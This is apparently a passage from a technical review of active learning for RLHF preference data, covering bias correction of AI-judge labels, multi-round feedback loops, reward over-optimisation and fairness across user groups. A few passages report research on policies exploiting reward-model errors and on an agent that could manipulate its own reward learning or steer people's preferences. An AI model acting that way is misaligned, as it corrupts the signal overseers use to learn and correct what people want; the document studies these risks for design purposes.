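| Selection rule | Proxy regret (thousandths) | Average loss on held-out votes | Accuracy on held-out votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (uncertainty sampling) | 13.42 | 0.6784 | 57.10% |
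| Random | 4.88 | 0.6727 | 58.22% |
| Information about θ, ignoring overlap | 2.81 | 0.6705 | 58.21% |
| D-optimal design | 2.45 | 0.6703 | 58.19% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 0.6699 | 58.27% |

NAOD's regret was 59% lower than that of random selection, but it predicted only 0.05 percentage points more of the held-out votes, which could easily be due to chance. It did better than the design that ignored the overlap for 15 of the 17 judges, and its advantage was largest for the judges whose biases were hardest to separate from people's preferences, as the theory predicts. Its advantage over D-optimal design shrank as the budgets grew, and had disappeared with 1,024 AI labels and at least 256 human labels.

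Uncertainty sampling did worse than the starting model, which had a regret of 8.86 without any new labels. The test doesn't show why. Near-ties often have small feature differences, which provide little information about θ, and the judge may also make larger errors on close comparisons. D-optimal design ignores the judge's bias when choosing comparisons but still achieved most of NAOD's improvement over uncertainty sampling, so NAOD's adjustment can't explain most of that improvement.

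The regret figures are also hard to apply to a real project. They measure distance from a fitted model that may not match people's actual preferences. The researchers learned the features from 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and AI labels, and did not count these comparisons in the budgets. A developer who already had that many human votes could fit the reference model instead. The archived judges were mostly older open-weight models, such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3, whose errors may differ from those of current judges. Du and colleagues tested their own method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

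### Correcting AI labels with a sample of human ones

At Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of one to two cents per synthetic example, AI labels for 10,000 comparisons would cost at most about $200. A developer can therefore have the judge label the whole pool and use active selection only to choose which comparisons people label as well. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give an estimator for this:

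estimate = (1/n) × sum over all comparisons of [f + (Y − f) × ξ / π].

Here f is the AI label, Y is the human label, and π is the probability that the developer sends the comparison to people. The indicator ξ is 1 if the comparison is sent and 0 if it isn't. The weight 1 / π corrects for the selection, as it does for any sample with known selection probabilities.

Suppose a pool has 800 coding and 200 advice comparisons, and the judge makes the same errors as in the first example. The AI labels give the longer answer 760 wins. The developer sends 10% of the coding comparisons and 40% of the advice comparisons to people, which is 80 of each. On average, people choose the longer answer 10 percentage points less often than the judge on coding, so the correction is −0.1 × 80 × 10 = −80. They choose it 10 points more often on advice, so the correction there is 0.1 × 80 × 2.5 = +20. The corrected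 total is the true 700 wins out of 1,000. The estimator is right on average however biased the judge is, as long as every comparison has some chance of going to people.

The variance is lowest when π is proportional to the expected size of the judge's error, so people should label the comparisons that the AI judge is likely to get wrong. These may not be the ones where the reward model is uncertain. A confidently wrong judge is a problem because π is then small and the rare corrections are very large. Zrnic and Candès reduce this risk by mixing in uniform sampling, which by default makes up half of the sampling rule when they update the model during collection.

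They tested the method on opinion polls, census records and protein data. To estimate Americans' approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election, it needed over 85% fewer responses than random sampling without predictions, but only about 25% fewer than random sampling with predictions, so most of the saving came from the predictions. Active selection gave less precise estimates than random sampling with predictions when the predictive model had only 10 training examples. Updating the model as responses arrived fixed this.

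Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, applied the method to GPT-4o's labels for politeness, political bias and attitudes to global warming. They asked GPT-4o how confident it was in each label, and trained a small model to predict its errors from its answers. They also multiplied the AI labels by a tuning weight λ between 0 and 1, so that the estimator can ignore a poor judge:

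estimate = (1/n) × sum of [λf + (Y − λf) × ξ / π].

Matching the method's precision with 500 human labels would have taken 30% to 319% more human labels, depending on the task. Intervals based on AI labels alone should have contained the true value 90% of the time, but did so in 0%, 2%, 52%, 69% and 90% of trials on the five tasks. The 0% was for global warming, where the AI labels got the direction of the effect wrong. GPT-4o agreed with people most closely on that same task, so good overall agreement doesn't make a judge's labels safe to use uncorrected.

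AI labels may help less with preferences because people disagree with each other. If people split 70–30 on every comparison, even a judge that knows this has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. That equals the variance of the human answers, so the AI labels don't reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose instead that 95% of people choose the same answer on each comparison, and that this is the longer answer in half of the comparisons. A judge that knows these probabilities has a squared error of 0.0475, while the variance of the answers is 0.25. If people label a tenth of the pool, each human label then gives as much precision as about 3.7 human labels would without the judge.

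### Training and ranking with corrected labels

A developer can use the same correction to train a reward model by replacing f and Y with the losses on the AI and human labels. The average is then an unbiased estimate of the loss that human labels for the whole pool would give. If the judge labels only comparisons that an acquisition rule has selected, the correction recovers people's answers for that set, and the developer still needs the selection weights to match the pool.

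The correction can fail with a flexible model. Suppose π = 0.1 and people choose the first answer where the judge chose the second. Under Bradley-Terry, the comparison acts as if its label were 0 + (1 − 0) × 10 = 10, although a real label can't exceed 1. In a linear model with plenty of data, similar comparisons offset this, but a network that can fit each comparison separately can lower its loss without limit by raising the first answer's score. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) describes the method's aim as estimating a few parameters, which is a different task from training a good predictor.

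Xia and colleagues nevertheless apply a related correction to direct preference optimisation. They compute the loss on the AI labels, estimate its bias using a smaller set of comparisons with both human and AI labels, and subtract that estimate. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, they report performance close to that of a model trained entirely on human labels. *DeDPO* (2026) reports similar results for diffusion models, which mainly generate images.

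Xia and colleagues use weights to correct for a difference between the models that wrote the answers in the two datasets. They don't choose the human comparisons actively. Each weight is a ratio of the probabilities that the two models would produce those answers, and it can be extreme for long answers. If each of 200 tokens is 5% more likely under one model, the ratio for a single answer is 1.05^200, or about 17,000.

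*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to combining AI labels with active selection on preference data. Its method, PP-Rank, ranks language models on a site like Chatbot Arena, using the same inverse weights as Chiang and colleagues and adding AI predictions for prompts that nobody has voted on. It tunes λ separately for each pair, so a judge that is unreliable on one pair can still help with the others.

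In experiments with real prompts, answers and AI-judge scores, PP-Rank gave narrower intervals than human votes alone. In fully simulated experiments, it cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision, by choosing cheaper pairs more often. The researchers prove that the site can't reduce random sampling to zero unless the judge is perfect, because the judge's error on a pair can't be measured from the data if people never vote on that pair.

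## Collecting preferences over many rounds

Developers usually collect preferences more than once. They fit a reward model, train a system on it, gather new comparisons and refit. An error in one round can distort the next round's data through three feedback loops. In the selection loop, the reward model's errors determine which comparisons go to judges. In the training loop, the system trained on the reward model writes the next answers to compare, so kinds of answer that scored badly disappear from the pool. In the exposure loop, what people see changes what they later say they prefer. A remedy for one of these loops may not address the others.

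### The selection loop

Suppose people like formal and chatty answers equally. A selector compares the two styles ten times, then drops any style that won three or fewer. All 1,024 possible sequences of results are equally likely, and the formal style wins three or fewer in 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 of them. The selector therefore wrongly drops the formal style 17% of the time. It drops the chatty style just as often, so it drops one of the two in about a third of cases.

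The selector never samples the dropped style again, so no later data correct the mistake. If that style won three of the ten comparisons, the reward model keeps scoring it ln(7/3), or 0.85 points, below the other. Each extra round is another chance to drop a style. If the selector repeats the test on ten new comparisons each round, the chance that both styles survive five rounds is only 12%. Even a style that judges prefer 60% of the time has a 5.5% chance of failing its first test.

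Now suppose the developer draws 10% of later queries at random from the pool and reconsiders each dropped style after another 1,000 labels. If the pool contains equal numbers of formal and chatty answers, paired at random, about 50 of the 100 random comparisons will compare the two styles. A style that began with 3 wins in 10 will then have about 28 in 60, or 47%. The chance that its win rate is still at or below 30% is about 0.3%, so the mistake is now almost always temporary. The correction is slower for a rare style, which random draws can miss, as they can the dose questions.

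### The training loop

Random queries can rescue a style only if the pool still contains it. In many projects the pool comes from the system itself, which researchers call the policy. Its developers train it to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a starting model. The penalty is usually β times the KL divergence between the two. The best policy under this objective writes each answer with a probability proportional to

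(starting model's probability) × e^(reward / β).

If the starting model writes each style half the time, β is 0.1, and the formal style's score is 0.85 too low, the best policy writes about 4,800 chatty answers for every formal one. Drawing a random share of queries from its output no longer helps, because 100 random comparisons contain 200 answers and the chance that any of them is formal is about 4%.

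The pool can narrow even when the reward model is accurate. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a reader with no strong preference between two synonyms. A Bradley-Terry model predicts nearly even choices, but the optimal policy uses one nearly all the time. With β at 0.1, a 55–45 preference becomes an 88–12 split in what the policy writes. Training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, so real systems may lose less variety.

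### Queries that match the current policy

There is still a good argument for asking about the current policy's behaviour. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied simulated robots that learn from comparisons between short clips of their own movement. A popular method, PEBBLE, picks the clips on which the predictions of several reward models differ most. Many of these clips showed behaviour that the current policy was unlikely to repeat, so the answers did little to improve it. Hu and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment.

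To fix this, they choose clips at random from the policy's most recent runs, usually the last ten. Adding only this change to PEBBLE considerably improved performance on the three tasks where they tested it. Their full method also trained the policy more often on recent experience and cut each labelled clip pair into several shorter ones. With 100 labels on a walking task, it scored 803, compared with 389 for PEBBLE and 949 for a policy trained on the true reward. Scores varied widely across the five runs, with standard deviations of 133 and 163.

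The researchers also tested a version that drew 20% or 50% of its queries from the whole store of past behaviour. It did worse on locomotion tasks than the version that drew queries only from recent runs. This is direct evidence that exploration wastes labels, and a developer who reserves a random share of queries should expect some loss in performance.

It is less clear how far the result carries over to language models. Each robot had one task, and a scripted judge ranked clips by the true reward, so old behaviour was mostly worse. But many people may still like a style that a language model has stopped using. Hu and colleagues measured task success, which wouldn't show a loss of variety.

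Their theoretical argument has a similar limit. It bounds the error in the estimated value of the policy's actions by

ε / (1 − γ) + α,

where ε is the reward model's average error on the current policy's behaviour, γ is the weight on later rewards, and α is the error from estimating long-run value. At γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 can grow to 1, so accuracy on current behaviour matters a great deal. But the bound concerns how well the developer can evaluate the current policy. It doesn't say whether the policy has abandoned something better.

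### On-policy and off-policy querying for language models

On-policy queries use answers from the model being trained, and off-policy queries use answers from other sources. *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two for Llama-2 7B, an open language model. In the off-policy version, GPT scored about 3,000 example answers from an existing dataset. In the on-policy version, it scored 1,700 of Llama-2's own answers, chosen with a core-set rule. A small evaluator trained on each set of scores then labelled many more answers for DPO training.

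The on-policy version gained 1.33 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark for following instructions, while the off-policy version gained 0.84. On a multiple-choice knowledge test with worked examples in the prompt, the on-policy version gained 1.26 and the off-policy version 0.02. Without the examples, the off-policy version gained slightly more, 0.66 compared with 0.54. These are averages over nine training runs, and the on-policy gains had standard deviations of more than 0.5.

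Much of the advantage of on-policy querying may come from its more balanced scores rather than from using the model's own answers. The example answers were mostly good, so nearly all got high scores, and Chen and colleagues could train on no more than 200 of them without teaching the evaluator to score everything highly. The model's own answers varied more in quality. A developer who already knows roughly how good the example answers are can find a balanced set with only 500 queries. That version beat on-policy querying with 400 queries on the same benchmarks.

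A comparison of 200 on-policy and 200 off-policy training examples had mixed results. On a set of hard reasoning problems, off-policy data lowered the model's score by 5.71 points when it answered directly, while on-policy data raised it by 1.27. When the model reasoned step by step, off-policy data raised the score by only 0.17 points and on-policy data lowered it by the same amount. Chen and colleagues studied one round, so their results don't cover later rounds, where the answers come from a policy trained on the previous round's data.

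*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives a further reason to use on-policy answers. It argues that a policy trained to maximise reward produces hard, informative examples for the reward model, because it tends to find answers that the model overrates. This is a kind of active selection without an acquisition rule. The proof needs local conditions, including that the policy is already exploiting the reward model's errors.

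### Matching the present or keeping the record

The trade-off between current and older data depends on whether the reward model can represent people's preferences. In an invented example, people most prefer 300-word answers, and an answer's true score is −(L − 3)², where L is its length in hundreds of words. In round one, the policy writes short answers, and judges compare answers of 100 and 200 words. The longer answer's true score is 3 points higher. The policy then learns to write longer answers, and in round two judges compare answers of 350 and 450 words. The longer answer's true score is now 2 points lower.

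Suppose the reward model scores each answer as w times L. Fitting it to round two alone gives w = −2, which correctly pushes a policy that writes 400-word answers towards shorter ones. With equal numbers of labels from both rounds, the longer answer wins 95% of comparisons in round one and 12% in round two, or about 54% overall. The fitted w is then 0.14, so the policy would make its answers even longer. Keeping the early data is therefore harmful for this model. Using only round two is also risky, because a negative w favours the shortest possible answer, and a large update would push the length below 300 words.

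If the reward model has a second parameter and scores answers as aL + bL², round two gives only one equation, a + 8b = −2. Many pairs of values satisfy it, and most put the best length in the wrong place. Round one adds a + 3b = 3, and solving the two equations gives a = 6 and b = −1, which puts the peak at exactly 300 words. This model needs the early data to learn the value of short answers, because the policy no longer writes them.

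### What happens over several rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the whole cycle four times and repeated most set-ups over eight random seeds. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a policy on a reward model. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the judges, and much smaller reward models learned from its choices. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts twice and the large model picked the better answer. The researchers looked for over-optimisation, in which the small model's score keeps rising while the large model's score falls.

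Over-optimisation was severe after one round. The policy's true score fell below zero once it had moved more than about 200 nats of KL divergence from its starting point. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the original model in every round kept positive scores even beyond that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained with every method the researchers tried.

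Training the reward model on data from all rounds worked better than using only the latest round. This supports keeping early comparisons, but they helped mainly by making the dataset larger, at least in this experiment, which used one simulated judge whose preferences never changed. When Wolf and colleagues kept the training set the same size by sampling from all rounds, the result was only slightly better than with the latest round alone.

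The starting point mattered more for recovery. When each round continued training the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in round two, and its average true score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. A version that combined data in the same way but restarted from the original model each time improved in every round. The researchers attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's answers had become so uniform that further training could change little. A developer whose pool of answers has narrowed should therefore go back to an earlier model rather than hope that new labels will repair the current one.

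*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which other algorithms that collect feedback during training "tank" after some number of batches. Its own method avoids the collapse, but the paper also used simulated judges.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) found that a reward model updated only on comparisons between the newest policy and its predecessor became slightly less accurate, while the policy's performance declined less. The paper suggests that data from the initial distribution help prevent forgetting and that newer comparisons reflect the current policy. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes reward models that a company retrained batch by batch for a deployed chatbot. Training on each new batch improved accuracy on that batch but did little to improve it on earlier ones. A good score on the latest data is therefore weak evidence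 of accuracy on other data.

### Why retraining may not remove an error

Retraining ought to fix overrated answers, since the policy produces many of them and judges mark them down. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, explain how the cycle can fail anyway. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed, but each answer the policy writes also becomes training data and changes the next reward model. They show that a policy that took this into account would maximise

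current reward + steering term,

where the steering term measures how training on the answer would change the reward that the policy collects overall. In a simplified version, the steering term is

−(r − U) × (squared size of the reward model's gradient),

where r is the model's score for the answer and U is its true value. The term penalises an overrated answer and favours an underrated one. Standard training leaves it out, so the policy keeps moving towards answers that the reward model overrates. The researchers call the result alignment collapse.

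In their small simulations, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences. This is consistent with the length example, where the linear model fits only the region the policy currently occupies. Increasing the reward model's capacity substantially improved standard training.

Gauthier and colleagues then tested their correction with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, over 500 rounds of updates. Another AI model compared the resulting systems' answers to 817 questions. The corrected system won 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties, but this version used the simulated judge's true preferences when choosing answers, which a developer wouldn't have. A practical version, which estimates the error from how much the reward model's prediction for a pair changed in the last update, won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. This is weak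 evidence of an improvement. The theory also assumes a loss function with a single minimum, which large neural networks don't have.

Other proposals change which data the developer collects or how they weight it. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a bonus for pairs of answers when past comparisons leave the difference in their scores uncertain. This pushes the policy to keep producing answers that those comparisons cover poorly. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reweights the old training data to correct for its mismatch with the current policy, without collecting new labels. Reweighting can't supply information about kinds of answers that nobody compared.

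### The exposure loop

What the system shows people can also change their answers. Recommender systems, which choose the films, products or posts that each user sees, can have a related problem. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney and colleagues simulated recommenders that learn from choices influenced by their own earlier recommendations. In the simulations, users' behaviour became more alike without a corresponding gain in how much they benefited.

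*T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool for studying recommender systems, reproduces this experiment. Each simulated user has a true utility for every item but knows it imperfectly, and chooses from a list where an item's position affects how much attention it gets. The researchers compare a recommender trained once with one retrained repeatedly on users' choices to isolate the effect of the loop. A developer could run the same comparison on simulated judges before starting a long project.

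These users' choices can converge because of which items they see, even if their tastes stay the same. In preference collection, tastes may shift too. Suppose half of all users prefer formal answers at the start, but 90% of the answers they see are formal. If the share preferring formal answers moves a fifth of the way towards 90% in each round, it rises to 58% after one round and 77% after five. The rate is invented, and neither simulation measures how quickly real preferences change.

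A random audit set labeled by current users wouldn't reveal this shift, because a reward model that predicts a 77% win rate for formal answers would look perfectly calibrated. The developer can instead give the same comparisons to people who have never used the system. If they still split evenly and the two groups are otherwise similar, exposure is a likely explanation for the difference.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse an agent that learns its reward while optimising it. Such an agent may deliberately manipulate what it learns, refuse to learn, or make decisions that are worse under every reward it might have. They define two properties that a learning process should have. The agent can't steer an unriggable process towards a reward that is easier to earn. An uninfluenceable process works by learning facts about the environment,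 which the agent can discover but not choose.

Choosing questions doesn't by itself break these conditions if preferences are fixed and the model is correct. In the earlier example with two possible rewards, judges pick the longer answer 80% of the time under one and 40% under the other, and each reward has a prior probability of one half. The learner therefore expects a judge to pick the longer answer 60% of the time. That choice would raise the first reward's probability to two thirds, and the opposite choice would lower it to one quarter. The average is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.5, the same as the prior. Any other question would also leave the average at 0.5, so the choice of question can't push the learner towards either reward on average.

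The average is no longer fixed when the system can change what people prefer. If the system writes better formal answers than chatty ones, showing people more formal answers can shift their preferences, which changes the learned reward and makes a high reward easier to get. Armstrong and colleagues' concern also limits the remedy that Gauthier and colleagues propose. In their setting, a policy that anticipates how its answers will affect the reward model corrects itself because the judges' true preferences stay fixed. If those preferences can change, the policy has an incentive to change them.

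### Working practice

Developers should draw some comparisons at random in every round, from a pool that includes more than the latest policy's answers. In the style example, suppose a fifth of the answers in each new pool come from the original model, which wrote half of its answers formally. About 10% of the pool is formal, instead of 0.02%, and 100 random comparisons contain about 20 formal answers. Hu and colleagues' results suggest keeping the random share modest when labels are scarce. Random sampling matters more when the developer wants the system to serve varied tastes than when the system has a single well-defined task.

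The developer should also keep all the early comparisons, along with the answers and the records of how the selector chose them. The developer can still weight some rounds more than others. As the length example shows, a developer can fit the reward model with and without the early rounds, and a large difference in the fitted parameters is a sign that the model is too simple.

A developer can compare rounds using a fixed audit set of random comparisons, collected at the start and never used for training. Each round also needs its own fresh random audit set. In the invented record below, each set contains 400 comparisons.

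| Round | Reward model's average score for the policy's answers | Accuracy on new comparisons | Accuracy on the fixed audit set | Formal answers from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 70% | 69% | 28% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 71% | 66% | 9% |
| 4 | 2.6 | 71% | 63% | 2% |

The score rises and accuracy on new comparisons holds steady, so a developer who looked only at those columns would see no problem. But on the fixed set of 400 comparisons, the fourth reward model gets 28 fewer right than the first. If the two models disagree on 60 of the 400, the standard error of the change is about √60, or 7.7 comparisons, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If each model were tested on a different set of 400, the standard error would be about 13. The developer shouldn't use the fixed set to choose between versions of the reward model, because repeated choices would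 gradually fit the models to it.

Other signs of narrowing are easy to track. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model over four rounds, with AI models supplying the labels. They classified its answers by features such as style, tone and informativeness, and measured the KL divergence between each round's mix of features and the first model's. Under two standard methods, the mix drifted steadily. Average answer length rose from 1,409 characters to 1,709 under one method and 2,412 under the other. The models' agreement with human judgements of harmlessness and honesty fell, although their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 improved.

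Kim and colleagues reduced the drift by assigning each prompt a preferred mix of features that matched the original human data. The resulting model had the highest win rate of those they compared, 15.2%, and its answers averaged 1,187 characters. Its harmlessness and honesty scores also rose. The method preserves only features listed in advance. Because AI models did the labelling, the drift in the other methods may partly reflect those models' bias toward longer answers.

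## Checking which groups of people and prompts were left out

Tracking answer styles between rounds doesn't show whether the data still cover everyone who will use the system. A group of users can be underrepresented because the developer labels few of the prompts its members write, or because few of the judges belong to the group.

Collecting more of a group's prompts doesn't make up for a lack of judges from the group. Suppose its members prefer the more informal answer to their own requests 70% of the time, while outsiders prefer it 40% of the time. If only outsiders judge, 50 labels on the group's prompts give a 95% interval of about 26% to 54% for the informal answer's win rate. With 150 labels the interval narrows to about 32% to 48%, so the developer becomes more confident in a wrong estimate of the group's preference.

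### The same rule can neglect a group or favour it

Suppose a group writes 10% of the prompts in a pool and the developer can pay for 500 labels. Random selection gives the group about 50. A selector based on committee disagreement gives it only 10, because the committee members agree about its prompts. The 95% margin on a win rate near one half is

1.96 × √(0.25 / n),

so it widens from about 14 to about 31 percentage points. Everyone else's margin shrinks from 4.6 points to 4.4. The group loses a lot of precision and the other users gain almost none.

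If the committee had disagreed about the group's prompts, the same rule might have given the group 150 labels. Its margin would then be 8 points, and everyone else's 5.2. The effect of selection on fairness therefore varies. Selection over-samples groups the model is uncertain about and under-samples groups it is confident about. Under-sampling does harm if the model is wrong, as with the medicine-dose questions.

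*Interpretable Active Learning* (2017) proposes tracking "uncertainty bias", which compares the model's uncertainty about a subgroup with its uncertainty about the majority. Developers can use this to spot when selection is about to concentrate on one group. However, the measure treats equal uncertainty as a good outcome, and a model can be equally confident about two groups while being wrong about one of them.

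### Experiments in which selection reduced the gap

Branchaud-Charron, Atighehchian and colleagues (2021), in *Can Active Learning Preemptively Mitigate Fairness Issues?*, compared expected information gain (BALD) with uniform random selection. They generated images of the letters "a" and "d" in red or blue and trained a network to tell the letters apart. One colour was rare in the first dataset, while in the second each letter usually appeared in its own colour, so the network could use colour as a shortcut. After labelling 10% of the data, they measured the gap in accuracy between the two colours on a balanced test set, using three random seeds.

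| Selection rule | Rare colour: gap (points) | Rare colour: accuracy | Colour shortcut: gap (points) | Colour shortcut: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4.67 | 88.5% | 10.73 | 87.2% |
| Uniform, balanced by colour | 2.40 | 90.7% | 10.34 | 86.9% |
| BALD | 2.11 | 94.1% | 3.56 | 91.7% |

BALD reduced both gaps without using the colour labels. Balancing the colours barely helped with the shortcut, probably because the rare cases there were combinations of letter and colour. A quota for each group can miss a rare combination in the same way.

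*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect in photographs of birds. In training, 95% of landbirds appeared on land and 95% of waterbirds on water, but the test images did not follow this pattern. Uncertainty sampling chose far more images with mismatched birds and backgrounds than random sampling. It raised average accuracy by 11 points and accuracy on mismatched images by 25. On product reviews, it also over-sampled rare product categories that the model had no labels for, but the gain was only about 1 point on average and 2.5 points for the worst-served tenth of reviewers. Networks without pretraining did no better with active selection, or did worse.

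Neither result transfers directly to preference data. Branchaud-Charron and colleagues designed their images to exclude labelling errors, irreducible noise and misspecification, but preference data often have all three.

### An experiment in which selection increased it

Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, started from a deliberately biased set of labels. The task was to find hate speech against religious groups in a collection of social media comments, 1.34% of which contained it. The starting set had 100 comments, including 50 hateful ones that all targeted Muslims. Each selection rule then chose 1,000 more, and the researchers measured how much of the hate speech against other religions the final classifier found. They repeated this 25 times.

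| Selection rule | Found, against Muslims | Found, against other religions |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | 10% | 2% |
| Random | 49% | 17% |
| Discriminative active learning | 53% | 55% |

The classifier confidently labelled hate speech against other religions as harmless, so uncertainty sampling rarely chose it. These comments made up 64% of the hateful comments in the pool but 39% of the hateful comments selected. Uncertainty sampling also did badly on hate speech against Muslims, so part of the failure came from a poor classifier.

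Discriminative active learning trains a second classifier to distinguish labelled from unlabelled items, then picks the items that look least like the labelled ones. Of the 101 hateful comments it selected, 94 targeted the missing religions. Core-set selection found only 16% of the hate speech against other religions, although neither method uses the first classifier's confidence. Silcock and Löwe could not explain the difference.

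A repeat of the experiment used news articles and started without any examples of sports stories. The active rules each found 86% to 91% of the sports stories, compared with 56% for random sampling. The classifier could separate news topics easily once it had seen a few examples. Both experiments used a pretrained language model, so pretraining doesn't guarantee that active selection will find a missing group.

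### Selection rules with a fairness target

Some rules include fairness in the choice of query. Anahideh, Asudeh and Thirumuruganathan (2020), in *Fair Active Learning*, score each candidate by

α × uncertainty + (1 − α) × expected reduction in unfairness.

To calculate the second term, they retrain the model once for each possible label and average the resulting unfairness, weighting each result by the current model's probability for that label. They rescale both terms to run from 0 to 1. With α = 0.6, a candidate with the highest uncertainty and the lowest expected reduction in unfairness scores 0.6, while one with an uncertainty of 0.5 and the highest expected reduction scores 0.7, so the rule picks the second.

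They tested the method on criminal records and census data, with 200 labels and 30 random splits. Ordinary active selection and random selection were about equally unfair, and the new rule was considerably fairer with similar accuracy. Their main measure was demographic parity, which requires predictions to be independent of group membership. Demographic parity is a poor target for a reward model, because a model that correctly predicted that two groups want different things would count as unfair.

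*Promoting Fairness in Learned Models by Learning to Active Learn* (Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) describes PANDA, a system that learns a rule for selecting examples. PANDA simulates many rounds of selection on data that already have labels and learns to pick examples that give high accuracy while keeping the disparity between groups below a limit. Sharaf and Daumé tested it on census data, using 400 labels to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, with men and women as the groups. Uncertainty sampling was more accurate than random sampling but had about the same disparity.

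PANDA and a simpler method, which labelled random examples and imposed the fairness limit during training, both kept the disparity low. PANDA was more accurate and balanced the error rates better, while the simpler method had less demographic disparity. Sampling only from the worse-served group produced more disparity than random sampling, so more labels from a group don't necessarily help it. Sharaf, Daumé and Ni (2022) later published a version of the work under the same title.

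These rules also depend on the labels being right. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) studies what happens when fairness-aware selection overlooks bias in the labels. One rule it tests uses uncertainty sampling to choose from only the disadvantaged group with probability p, and from the whole pool otherwise. If outsiders judge that group's prompts, the rule collects more of their mistakes, as in the informal-answer example.

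### Choosing judges as well as comparisons

A standard reward model makes the same prediction for every judge. Suppose 90% of judges belong to a majority that prefers answer A 80% of the time, and the other 10% prefer it only 20% of the time. The overall win rate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. A model that predicts 74% is perfectly calibrated on average, but its prediction is 54 points too high for the minority. Uncertainty sampling treats this comparison as fairly settled and selects others instead.

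Disagreements like this seem to be common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Diverging Preferences*, 2024) found that most disagreements between annotators came from factors such as unclear requests or differing tastes in style, rather than noise. They also found that standard Bradley-Terry reward models and AI judges fail to account for these disagreements.

Some methods choose the judge as well as the comparison. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply D-optimal design to both. They assume that everyone shares one reward but that judges differ in "rationality", β, so that

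P(judge prefers A) = logistic(β × score difference).

Each judge can have a different β for each subject, such as law or mathematics. This makes sense when judges differ in expertise, but is risky when they differ in taste. Suppose the shared reward gives the detailed answer a 73% chance of winning, and a judge from a minority picks it only 27% of the time. Since β can't be negative, the best fit for this judge is β = 0, which models the judge as answering at random. The information in a label is proportional to β², so the rule would never select this judge again. A judge who picks the detailed answer 60% of the time gets β = 0.41, and each of their labels counts about a fifth as much as one from a judge with β = 1.

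Other methods aim to learn how annotators disagree. In *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024) choose items first and then annotators, aiming to capture the full range of opinion. Across seven subjective tasks, their approach used data more efficiently and did well on measures that give minority and majority views equal weight. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) also treats choosing an annotator as a separate step, in which a developer might pick someone who represents a minority.

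Developers also select labellers before any algorithm runs. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that Meta screened labellers for Llama 2 partly on their agreement with the company's guidelines on sensitive topics, and did not publish their number or demographics. It isn't clear whether the screening applied to those who labelled preferences.

### Evidence from preference data

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes what is probably the most useful public dataset for studying these effects. The dataset links 8,011 conversations with 21 language models to profiles of the 1,500 people, from 75 countries, who held them. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated the answers, so the dataset records who wrote each prompt and who judged the answers.

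The topics people raised depended partly on who they were. For example, older people discussed travel and elections more than younger people did. A selector that skips travel questions because it rates them as easy would therefore tend to leave out older people's prompts, even if it had no information about age.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels of 100 people, each of which chose the language model with the highest average rating. Among participants in the United States, all-white panels seemed to choose models that the whole population rated slightly higher than those chosen by representative panels, but non-white people were worse off, which the population average did not show. The panels chose between finished models and were drawn at random, not by active selection.

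No published study appears to have measured whether active selection makes a reward model better or worse for particular groups. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* lists neglect of minority preferences as a possible side effect of its method and leaves the question to future research. The classification experiments suggest that selection can help a group when the model clearly represents how the group differs from others but is unsure about those differences. Selection is likely to harm a group that is missing from the starting labels when the model extrapolates confidently. Neither kind of experiment reliably estimates the size of the effect for preferences.

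### Setting quotas and auditing each group

A developer who can identify groups should record each prompt writer's group separately from the judge's group. The simplest protection is stratified selection, which sets a quota for each group and applies the acquisition rule within that group. In the example of 500 labels, a quota of 100 for the 10% group gives a margin of error of about 10 points. Part of each quota should still be chosen at random, and members of each group should judge that group's prompts.

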